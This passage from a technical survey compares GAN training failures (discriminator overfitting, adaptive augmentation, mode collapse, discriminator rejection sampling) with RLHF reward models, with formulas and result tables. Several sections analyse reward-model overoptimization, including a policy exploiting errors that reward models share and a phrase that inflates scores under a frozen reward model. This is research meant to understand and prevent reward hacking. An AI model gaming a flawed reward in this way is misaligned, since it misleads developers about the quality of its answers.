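Altering both real and generated images, but only when training the discriminator, worked even worse. The discriminator identified altered images with over 90% accuracy but recognized fewer than 10% of the unaltered generated images. Although it was still learning at every step, it never trained on unaltered images, which were the ones it had to score when the generator trained. The generator could therefore fool it easily.

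Even when the changes apply everywhere, some can leak. Suppose each image has probability $p$ of being turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. If all the real faces are upright, the share still upright after this is

$$1 - p + \frac{p}{4} = 1 - \frac{3p}{4}$$

At $p = 0.8$, 40% of the images are upright and 20% point in each of the other three directions. A generator that makes every face sideways would produce a different mixture, so the discriminator could detect the error. At $p = 1$, 25% of the images point in each direction whatever the generator does, so the discriminator can't detect which way a face should point.

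Karras and colleagues proved that an augmentation doesn't leak if the original distribution of images can be recovered from the augmented one, even if individual images can't be. Blanking out 90% of images at random is safe in principle, because the remaining 10% still show what the originals looked like. In practice, leaks can start before the theoretical limit. Generated faces always had the correct orientation when $p$ was below about 0.85, and the researchers considered values below 0.8 safe.

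### Setting the strength automatically

The best strength depends on the size of the dataset and changes during training. Karras and colleagues therefore adjusted it with a measure of overfitting that needs no validation images:

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$$

$r_t$ is the average sign of the discriminator's raw output on training images. It is 0 when half the outputs are positive and 1 when all of them are. The target was 0.6, which corresponds to 80% positive outputs, since $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Every four batches, the program raised the augmentation probability $p$ slightly if $r_t$ was above the target and lowered it if $r_t$ was below. The method is called adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA).

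| Training faces | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 10,000 | 30.74 | 8.13 |
| 30,000 | 12.31 | 5.46 |
| 70,000 | 5.28 | 4.30 |
| 140,000 | 3.71 | 3.81 |

Training on 5,000 faces with ADA gave a better FID than training on 30,000 without it, but the benefit disappeared at 140,000. On cat images, ADA lowered FID from 186.91 to 43.25 with 1,000 images but raised it from 7.98 to 9.22 with 200,000.

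With 1,000 faces, ADA's FID was about the same as that of a hypothetical generator that only copies its training images, so FID can't show whether the generated faces are new. With 2,000 faces, $p$ rose past the safe range, and FID began to worsen once $p$ passed about 0.5.

Limiting the critic's slope did not solve this problem. With 2,000 faces, Karras and colleagues measured an average FID of 78.80 for the baseline, 79.19 with WGAN-GP's penalty and 88.71 with spectral normalization, compared with 16.49 for ADA. A discriminator can satisfy a slope limit and still give its highest scores to the faces it has memorized.

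### Discriminators built on pretrained features

Another remedy is to give the discriminator features that it doesn't have to learn from the small dataset. In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used vision networks, including CLIP, that were pretrained on large image collections. They froze each network and trained a small classifier, or head, on top of it to separate real images from generated ones. They trained the generator against these discriminators and the original StyleGAN2 discriminator together.

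They chose the networks by testing how well a linear classifier could separate real from generated images using each network's features. They added the network that did best, trained the GAN for a while and repeated the test.

Compared with ADA alone, adding three networks lowered FID from 19.57 to 10.58 on 1,000 face images and from 41.14 to 12.19 on 1,000 cat images. With 10,000 cat images, the method reached an FID of 6.86, the same as StyleGAN2 trained on all 1.6 million. A discriminator built on pretrained features was also more accurate on validation images than the ordinary one.

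Further tests on 1,000 cat images showed that the pretrained features made most of the difference:

| Change to StyleGAN2 with ADA | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 41.14 |
| Longer training | 39.36 |
| A second ordinary discriminator | 37.01 |
| A frozen network with random weights, plus a head | 33.77 |
| A frozen CLIP network, plus a head | 15.49 |

When the researchers let CLIP's weights train as well, FID rose to twice the baseline and they stopped the run. Training also diverged when they used only pretrained discriminators, without the original one.

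The gains were smaller in human judgments than in FID. Participants compared pairs of images from models trained on 1,000 examples and preferred the new method's cats 63.5% of the time but its faces only 53.8% of the time, although FID for faces had nearly halved.

One possible reason is that FID's Inception network and many pretrained discriminators were trained on the same ImageNet classes. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) compared StyleGAN2 with a GAN whose discriminator used ImageNet features. The two had similar FIDs on faces, but people rated StyleGAN2's images significantly better. Kumari and colleagues left the Inception network out of their set of discriminators because FID uses it, but some of the networks they kept were also trained on ImageNet.

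The same problem could affect RLHF experiments if the reward model and the gold reward start from the same pretrained language model. The policy could then exploit errors that the two share, and the gold score would rise along with the reward model's score.

### When a critic needs to generalize

Brock and colleagues' argument is persuasive for BigGAN. During training, the discriminator only had to provide a signal for improving the generator's current images, and it had just trained on images from nearly the same generator. It never had to score validation photographs.

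StyleGAN2 shows that the argument has limits even for a GAN. A discriminator that memorizes a million varied photographs may still guide the generator toward realistic images in general. With 1,000 faces, the memorized examples are few and far apart, so guidance toward them is less useful. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the finding that remedies that improved validation accuracy also improved the images when data were scarce.

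A frozen critic is different, as another BigGAN experiment showed. Shortly before a run was due to collapse, Brock and colleagues froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. The generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300. Under BigGAN's loss function, this means generated images scored about 300 on average, while a real image adds nothing to the loss if it scores at least 1. When they froze the generator instead, the discriminator remained stable.

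This experiment is close to the test proposed in the dispute about generated faces, and the images deteriorated, as predicted. The run was already approaching collapse, so a more stable model might have lasted longer. BigGAN's discriminator used spectral normalization, which evidently didn't prevent the generator from reaching very high scores.

Brock and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't apply to a frozen reward model, which has to score answers unlike the ones that people compared. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original dataset is only a partial check, because those answers resemble the training answers more than they resemble the policy's later ones.

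Regular retraining would make a reward model's situation more like a discriminator's, but only if the new comparisons include the policy's current answers. In Zhao and colleagues' failed setup, the discriminator trained constantly and still couldn't recognize the images it had to score.

One part of the argument also applies to reward models, namely that a critic's accuracy matters less than the training signal it provides. A reward model can rank answers correctly but give them such similar rewards that the policy learns very little, as described earlier. A frozen reward model needs to give usefully different rewards and also generalize well.

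### Remedies for reward models

Memorization can be more harmful in a reward model than in a discriminator because preference labels are noisy. If a share $q$ of labelers prefers the more popular answer in every pair, two labelers agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.84. A reward model that matches 98% of such labels must have memorized many judgments that other labelers would reverse. InstructGPT's developers found that a single pass through their shuffled comparisons caused overfitting, because each answer appeared in several comparisons. They avoided this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

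More data is the most direct remedy, and larger preference datasets tend to delay overoptimization. But adding comparisons between the starting model's answers does little to cover the unusual answers a policy may learn to write later.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a reward, and training the whole network on comparisons. Kumari and colleagues' results raise the question of whether to freeze part of the network instead. Freezing would leave fewer weights available for memorizing labels, but the fixed features might not distinguish a good answer from one that only sounds good. Their training diverged when the CLIP network was trainable, but that was in a GAN, where the discriminator can overpower the generator, so it isn't strong evidence against training a whole reward model and then holding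 it fixed while the policy trains.

A second ordinary discriminator helped StyleGAN2 only slightly, while a network with different pretraining helped a lot. This suggests that an ensemble of reward models would be harder to exploit if its members were built from different base models, since reward models trained from the same base model on the same comparisons are likely to share errors.

Augmentation is harder to adapt. A developer could randomly reword answers before the reward model scores them, both when training the reward model and when training the policy. Rewording would often remove an exploit that depends on an exact phrase. But if every answer were reworded, the policy's own phrasing would no longer affect its reward, so it could write badly without a penalty. This would be a leak like the one that turned generated faces sideways.

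Rewording only some of the answers would fix the leak but bring back part of the exploit. Suppose a phrase adds 5 points to an answer's score, rewording removes that gain, and 80% of answers are reworded. The phrase still adds 1 point on average, and a policy trained against a frozen reward model can keep collecting it. In a GAN, the discriminator would receive the phrase in the other 20% of outputs and could learn to penalize it.

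## Mode collapse in GANs and lost diversity in language models

A generator can produce convincing images and still leave out most of what the data contain. One trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal might produce only dogs. Researchers call this mode collapse, because each kind of animal is a mode of the data. Language models can lose variety in a similar way, for example by giving nearly the same answer every time someone asks for a story idea.

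Mode collapse in a GAN comes from how the generator and discriminator respond to each other, but in a language model it can come from the training objective alone, even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Suppose the data contain images A and B in equal numbers, and the generator produces A 60% of the time. The optimal discriminator scores A at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6) = 0.45 and B at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56. If those scores stay fixed, the generator does best by producing B every time. The optimal scores then become 0.33 for B and 1 for A, so the generator does best by switching entirely to A.

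Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the generator does best against any fixed discriminator by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring image. Each update therefore partly collapses the generator toward that image. The discriminator then lowers its score there, and the generator moves toward a different image. Whether this cycle dies out depends on how fast the two networks change.

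"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" (Metz et al., 2016) tested an ordinary GAN on points in a plane, grouped in eight small Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring. The generator kept moving around the ring from cluster to cluster without settling, and it never covered more than one cluster at a time.

With a frozen reward model, only the first half of this cycle occurs, because the reward model never lowers the score of an answer that the policy starts to produce more often.

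### Anticipating the discriminator's next steps

Metz and colleagues' remedy, called unrolling, trains the generator against the discriminator as it will be after $K$ more updates. If $f$ is the GAN objective, $\theta_G$ the generator's weights and $\theta_D^K$ the discriminator's weights after those updates, the generator follows the gradient

$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

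Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second term measures how the discriminator would change in response to a change in the generator. In the example with A and B, the first term favors B because B currently scores higher, while the second counts against B because its score will fall as the generator produces more of it.

Unrolling also damps the rotation in the Dirac-GAN. With one unrolled critic step of size $\eta$, the generator's velocity near the center changes from $-\psi/2$ to about $-\psi/2 - \eta\theta/2$. The added term pulls $\theta$ toward the data, much as R1 pulls the critic's slope toward zero.

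On the ring, a GAN with 10 unrolled steps quickly spread over all eight clusters. Metz and colleagues also used StackedMNIST, a dataset in which each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each color channel, for 1,000 possible combinations. A digit classifier counted how many combinations appeared among 25,600 generated images:

| Discriminator size relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
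|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small. The networks in this test were deliberately small, because reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. Unrolling would change nothing for a frozen reward model, since the extra term is zero when the critic doesn't change in response to the policy.

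### Small discriminators and the birthday test

A discriminator usually scores one image at a time, so it can discourage repetition only by learning to recognize the images the generator produces too often. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a discriminator of limited size may be unable to do this.

Their argument considers a generator that produces only $m$ images, drawn at random from the data. For any one discriminator, the average score over these images differs from the average over all the data by roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators. Once $m$ exceeds about $p/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms, every one of them gives the $m$ images and the full data average scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other.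 Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

With a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 100 million images, more than almost any GAN's training set. The theorem therefore shows that the GAN objective allows a generator to miss modes, but it doesn't predict how many a real generator will miss.

To measure this, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, adapted the birthday paradox, the fact that among only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. If a generator produces $N$ images with equal probability, the chance of a duplicate among $M$ samples is about

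$$1 - e^{-M^2/2N}$$

Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. For two GANs trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. With a batch size of $M = 400$ and a duplicate probability of one half, the birthday-problem formula gives about 115,000 distinct faces. Arora and Zhang used the rougher estimate $M^2$, or 160,000. By either estimate, the generators produced fewer distinct faces than there were training photographs, though the duplicates weren't copies of those photographs.

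The problem was worse for some other kinds of images. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 produced duplicate cars in batches of only 50, which suggests it could produce about 2,500 distinct cars. Duplicates would also appear if the GAN could produce many more cars but repeated a few of them very often. In either case, its output would fail to match the data.

Arora and Zhang also varied the discriminator's size and found that the number of distinct faces rose roughly in proportion to it before leveling off. They called the test crude, but its result agrees with the theorem and with the StackedMNIST results.

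A larger reward model would not protect diversity in this way. Its training comparisons don't show how often the policy gives each answer, and once the reward model is frozen, it gives an answer the same score no matter how often the policy repeats it.

### Comparing each generated image with a real one

Huang and colleagues also used StackedMNIST to compare two loss functions for R3GAN, the model they introduced. Training diverged with either loss when they used R1 alone, but was stable when they added R2. With both penalties, the classic GAN loss covered 693 of the 1,000 combinations, and a relativistic pairing loss covered all of them.

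The pairing loss also made the frequencies of the combinations more equal. The KL divergence from equal frequencies was 0.93 for the classic loss and 0.08 for the pairing loss. A generator would have a divergence of 0.93 if it used only 396 combinations, all equally often, and 0.08 if it used 925. The networks were small, so the count of 693 isn't a fixed property of the classic loss.

The classic loss scores real and generated images separately. The relativistic pairing loss uses the difference between a real image's score and a generated image's score:

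$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\right]$$

*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) proves that a class of losses, including the classic one, has exponentially many bad basins, which are regions where training can get stuck. In practice, these basins look like mode collapse. The paper also proves that the pairing loss has no bad basins.

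A small calculation shows the difference. Let the data again be A and B, and let the generator produce two images, each paired with one of the real images. Assume that the discriminator is always optimal and can tell any two images apart. The generator tries to make these values as low as possible:

| The two generated images | Classic objective | Pairing objective |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | −0.95 | −0.35 |
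| A and something unlike either | −0.69 | −0.35 |
| A and B | −1.39 | −0.69 |

To stop repeating A, the generator has to change one image gradually into B, and on the way that image resembles neither. Under the classic loss, the objective gets worse as soon as the image leaves A, so training pushes it back. Under the pairing loss, the objective stays at −0.35 until the image reaches B and then improves. It doesn't get worse in between because the image paired with B was already losing its comparison completely while it was still at A.

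This example keeps each generated image paired with the same real one, but Huang and colleagues' loss averages over random pairs. With every combination included, the pairing values become −0.35, −0.17 and −0.69, so leaving A raises the loss again. The proof may therefore explain only part of R3GAN's result. Even without bad basins, gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the solution, and Huang and colleagues proved that it sometimes won't without a gradient penalty.

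A Bradley-Terry reward model uses a loss of the same form, but this doesn't protect the policy. The loss helps a GAN's generator because the discriminator keeps comparing the generator's current images with the data. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between older answers, and the policy then maximizes the resulting score without its new answers being compared with anything.

### The most rewarding answer and the KL penalty

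Korbak and colleagues showed that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, assuming no ties, because giving any other answer would lower its average reward. If the best answer earns 1.00 and the next best earns 0.99, the policy always gives the first.

The KL penalty changes the optimum to the reweighted starting model derived earlier. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, used that formula to compare any two answers:

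$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the starting model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy gives the higher-reward one $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often. Keeping the ratio at or below 2 to 1 would require $\beta$ of at least 1.44. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, where a reward difference of only 0.1 produces a ratio above $10^{43}$.

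An accurate model of human preferences can produce the same effect. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer 1 and 40% prefer answer 2. The correct Bradley-Terry reward difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that starts at even odds gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

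When correct answers have equal rewards, lowering $\beta$ doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities from what it was in the starting model, so a correct but unusual answer remains unusual. When a rare answer has a higher reward, $\beta$ mostly determines which answer is more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a rare answer with a reward of 1.0 becomes more likely than a more common one with a reward of 0.75 when $\beta$ drops below about 0.13.

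*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the KL penalty as protection against mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give. This is true, but it does not guarantee variety. In the example with a ratio of 22,000, the second answer still has a positive probability, but most users would never see it.

### The direction of the KL penalty

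KL divergence isn't symmetric. RLHF normally uses the reverse form, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's own answers. The forward form, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the starting model's answers and becomes very large if the policy stops giving some of them. Many researchers therefore blame reverse KL for lost diversity.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. They show that the optimal policy under a forward penalty gives each answer $y$ a probability of $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As before, answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratios, and a weak penalty concentrates the policy on the best answers.

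The direction of the KL penalty still affects how extreme the result is. For two answers that start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal probability ratio at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 20 with a forward penalty and 22,000 with a reverse penalty. At $\beta = 0.001$, the forward ratio rises to about 2,000. A forward penalty therefore preserves more variety at the same $\beta$, but it doesn't preserve much when $\beta$ is small.

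Some of the evidence for forward KL comes from using it differently. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained models on mathematics and database queries with automatically checked answers. Models trained with reverse KL, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their method applies forward KL only to problems the starting model already solves reliably, using answers saved from that model, and places no penalty on harder problems. This is close to rehearsing old correct answers, so its success doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis.

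### Collapse when the reward is exact

When a rule checks a model's answers during training, there is no learned critic whose errors could explain a loss of diversity. The loss shows up when the model gets several attempts at each problem. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 30% of its attempts. Its success rate is 30% with one attempt and 94% with eight. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, its success rate becomes 50% however many attempts it gets. *The Choice of Divergence* reports this pattern, in which the success rate rises for single attempts but falls for multiple attempts.

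GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2, and either answer earned a reward of 1. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favored before this training.

The optimal policy doesn't fully explain this, since with equal rewards it should keep the starting model's ratio. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. In a simplified model with no KL penalty, the ratio between outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

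$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the outcome's probability and $a_i$ is its advantage, its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another 30% of the time, and wrong answers the other 20%. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so the more common answer becomes more likely relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward. The effect weakens as wrong answers disappear, but it never reverses. A weak KL penalty may not counteract it.

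Sinha and colleagues then trained policies to move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares several outputs for the same prompt. Even with an exploration bonus, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region. The reward was a known formula, so errors in a learned critic couldn't have caused the collapse.

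Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group. If eight of ten samples reach one outcome and two reach another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.25 for each of the eight and 5 for each of the two, so each outcome's total is 10. On the grid, this recovered all four regions and cut the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The improvement was much smaller in four dimensions. The method also requires counting how often each outcome occurs, which is harder for essays than for positions on a grid.

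Losing variety can also reduce quality by ending the search too early. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on optimization problems with many valid solutions but few good ones. They raised solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference level by adding a term that spread probability over the sampled solutions according to their rewards.

### Diversity lost before and during reinforcement learning

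Reinforcement learning may not cause all of the diversity loss in a finished chatbot. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of questions on which cultures differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. They saved copies of the models throughout training and tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics the training questions had not covered.

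Supervised fine-tuning trains models to imitate chosen answers, without a reward model. Models trained this way favored the trained side on nearly all the new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. RLHF and direct preference optimization also shifted the models' default answers toward that side.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view, and refusal explained only a small share. Weaker regularization toward the starting model made this loss of ability worse. Training only on identifying views restored much of the ability while mostly preserving the new default.

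Dierking and colleagues show that imitation can narrow a model before RLHF begins, but they made the training one-sided on purpose, so their results don't measure how much variety a typical chatbot has lost. During RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the narrowed model. When two answers earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in that model, so the penalty can't bring back variety that imitation removed.

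### Whether mode collapse and overoptimization are related

In an online discussion of AI progress, the writer Gwern Branwen said he saw no evidence from large GANs that their training problems remained unsolved. He pointed to BigGAN and to an explanation from Brock, its lead developer, that generators drop modes because training batches contain too little variety. Another participant replied that developers have to be careful when training a model against a learned measure of quality, and cited overoptimization in InstructGPT.

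A third commenter thought GAN mode collapse was largely unrelated to an experiment on overoptimization. He noted that the experiment's reward model had learned only from the original policy's answers, whereas a discriminator keeps training on the generator's new outputs.

Mode collapse and overoptimization are separate failures. Overoptimization requires an error in the critic, because with a perfect reward a higher score always means a better answer. Mode collapse can occur without such an error, as the grid experiment shows. A policy can also overoptimize without collapsing, for example by writing thousands of different answers that are all overconfident.

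"Largely unrelated" is too strong for RLHF, however, because both failures can come from the same exponential weighting. Suppose ten answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, that answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, so the optimal policy gives it 94% of the time. The critic's error causes this collapse, and it would also lower average quality if the overrated answer were worse than the others.

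Correcting the reward model would give the ten answers equal shares again. But if one answer really were better by 0.5, an accurate reward model would produce the same 94%, and retraining it would not change that share. To tell the two failures apart, a developer could have people judge answers individually and also compare many answers to the same prompt. Poor answers with high scores indicate overoptimization, while good answers that are nearly identical indicate collapse.

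Branwen's optimism about scale has some support for GANs, since larger discriminators gave more variety in tests by Arora and Zhang and by Metz and colleagues. That optimism doesn't extend to RLHF, because a larger reward model may make fewer errors but still can't detect that the policy is repeating itself.

Some remedies for collapse could even make overoptimization worse. GX-Chen and colleagues' method picks a common answer $z$ whose reward is above a threshold, then replaces the reward of every other answer $y$ above the threshold with

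$$r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

In the formula for the optimal policy, the added term cancels the difference between the starting model's probabilities for $y$ and $z$, so all answers above the threshold become equally likely. This worked well in the task with 1 and 2, where many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. But with a learned reward, it also removes the KL penalty's protection against strange answers that the reward model overrates. An answer a million times less likely than $z$ under the starting model would receive a bonus of about 1.4 at $\beta = 0.1$.

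That didn't happen in GX-Chen and colleagues' test on open-ended chat prompts. Their method scored 1.45 with a reverse penalty and 1.60 with a forward one on a separate reward model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, though that reward model could share errors with the one used in training. The method also improved most measures of variety. Other developers add a discriminator's score to the reward, which can restore variety if the discriminator keeps learning which outputs have become too common.

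## Discriminator rejection sampling compared with best-of-n sampling

A critic can also improve a generator's outputs after training, by choosing among them. GAN developers normally discard the discriminator after training, but Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, used it to filter the generator's images. Developers of language models use a reward model in a similar way in best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest reward becomes the output.

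Both methods use a frozen critic. Rejection sampling is meant to keep outputs in the same proportions as the data, while best-of-n selects the output with the highest score. When the critic has errors, drawing more outputs can therefore make best-of-n results worse, but it doesn't increase the share of bad outputs that rejection sampling keeps.

### From a discriminator's score to the data distribution

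Rejection sampling is an old statistical method for drawing from one distribution when only samples from another are available. It needs the density ratio between the two, which follows from the formula for the optimal discriminator:

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)} = \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = e^{\ell(x)}$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the discriminator's raw output. The procedure is:

1. Freeze the generator and train the discriminator further, until it stops improving on validation data.
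2. Generate 10,000 images and record the highest ratio among them as $M$.
3. Generate a new image and compute its ratio.
4. Keep the image with probability ratio/$M$, and otherwise discard it.

If a later image has a higher ratio than $M$, that ratio becomes the new $M$.

Suppose a generator's outputs are 90% ordinary, 9% good and 1% exploits, which are bad outputs that a flawed critic might overrate. The data are 60% ordinary and 40% good, with no exploits. With correct ratios, $M$ is 4.44:

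| Kind of output | Generator | Data | Ratio | Chance of keeping it | Kept, as a share of all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 15% | 13.5% |
| Good | 9% | 40% | 4.44 | 100% | 9% |
| Exploit | 1% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The filter keeps 22.5% of the draws, split 13.5 to 9, or 60 to 40, so the kept outputs match the data exactly. Each kept output takes 4.44 draws on average. When the ratios are correct, this average always equals $M$.

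Keeping only outputs that score above some threshold would be simpler, but it would remove all the ordinary outputs, which are most of the data. Rejection sampling still can't supply a kind of output that the generator never produces.

### The shift that makes the method practical

For GANs trained on real images, $M$ is so large that the basic method rejects almost every sample. When Azadi and colleagues applied it to a GAN trained on ImageNet, 98.9% of the generated images had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance.

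They therefore added a constant, $\gamma$, to adjust the acceptance rate. If $a$ is the original acceptance probability, the filter now keeps the image with probability

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \gamma\right)$$

Lowering $\gamma$ multiplies every image's odds of acceptance by the same factor. At $\gamma = -9.2$, the factor is about 10,000. An image whose original acceptance probability was 0.0001 now has a 50% chance, and one whose original probability was 0.01 has a 99% chance. The better image should be accepted 100 times as often as the other but is now accepted only about twice as often, so the kept images no longer match the data exactly, even if the discriminator is perfect.

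The shift also helps when the discriminator is wrong. If the discriminator gives one image a ratio that is far too high, that ratio sets $M$ and lowers every other image's chance of being accepted. Lowering $\gamma$ raises those chances again.

### Results on a grid of Gaussians and on ImageNet

Azadi and colleagues first trained a small GAN on points from 25 narrow Gaussian clusters arranged in a grid. They counted a generated point as high quality if it was within four standard deviations of a cluster's center. Discriminator rejection sampling raised the share of high-quality points from 70% to 90%, and the average number of clusters covered stayed at 24.8.

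"Discriminator Rejection Sampling" also reports results for a hard threshold with the same acceptance rate. The threshold missed 5 of the 25 clusters when the discriminator was trained to convergence, and 21 when it wasn't. In the clusters it reached, the version without convergence had the highest share of good points of any method tried. A threshold is closer to best-of-n than to rejection sampling, and this result shows how selecting for a high score can raise quality while losing most of the data's variety.

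On ImageNet, "Discriminator Rejection Sampling" used the Self-Attention GAN (SAGAN), then the best model for generating images by class, and its own version of SAGAN, improved with further training. SAGAN's discriminator doesn't output probabilities, so an extra layer, trained on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, produced them.

| Model | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAN | 52.34 | 18.21 |
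| SAGAN with rejection sampling | 61.44 | 17.14 |
| Improved SAGAN | 62.36 | 14.79 |
| Improved SAGAN with rejection sampling | 76.08 | 13.57 |

(The paper's abstract gives the last FID as 13.75.) For the improved model, the Inception Score rose by 22% while FID fell by only 8%. Part of the gain may come from the filter keeping more images that are easy to classify, which the Inception Score rewards more directly than FID does. Making the filter stricter raised the Inception Score up to a point, after which rejecting more images brought no benefit.

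### Comparing candidates in a chain and working within a budget

Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoided the need to estimate $M$. Their method holds one current image and repeatedly compares it with a newly generated candidate. It switches to the candidate with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{candidate's ratio}}{\text{current image's ratio}}\right)$$

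In the example above, a chain holding an ordinary output always accepts a good candidate, while a chain holding a good output switches to an ordinary one 15% of the time. In the long run, 60% of the chain's outputs are ordinary and 40% are good. Turner and colleagues started each chain from a real image, which is already a sample from the right distribution, and often compared 640 candidates to produce each image.

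The method needs accurate probabilities, so they recalibrated the discriminator on held-out data. For a standard convolutional GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the Inception Score rose from 2.88 to 3.07 with discriminator rejection sampling and to 3.38 with their method, both with a recalibrated discriminator. In a one-dimensional test, the generator almost never produced one of the four clusters in the data. Their method recovered this cluster, but rejection sampling with the $\gamma$ shift missed it.

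Calibration alone isn't enough, however, because a classifier that guesses at random is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of real and generated images, although it can't tell them apart (Liu, Kothari and Alahi, *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2019). *The Implicit Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm* (2019) assumes the discriminator is imperfect and bounds how far the resulting samples can be from the data.

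Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, asked which filter is best if a user can afford only $K$ draws per kept output on average. They proved that the answer is to keep an output with probability

$$\min\left(\frac{c_K \cdot \text{ratio}}{M},\, 1\right)$$

where the constant $c_K$ makes the acceptance rate equal to $1/K$. This filter brings the kept outputs as close to the data as the budget allows under a whole family of distance measures, including both directions of KL divergence. It also limits the effect of the critic's errors, because keeping one draw in $K$ can increase an output's share by at most a factor of $K$.

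### Best-of-n and its distance from the starting model

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so doubling every reward or adding 5 to all of them doesn't change which sample it selects. Unlike discriminator rejection sampling, it doesn't need density ratios or their maximum.

Its KL divergence from the starting model has a simple formula. Replace each answer's reward with its rank $u$ among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has a rank spread evenly over that range, while the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. If no two answers tie, the divergence is

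$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

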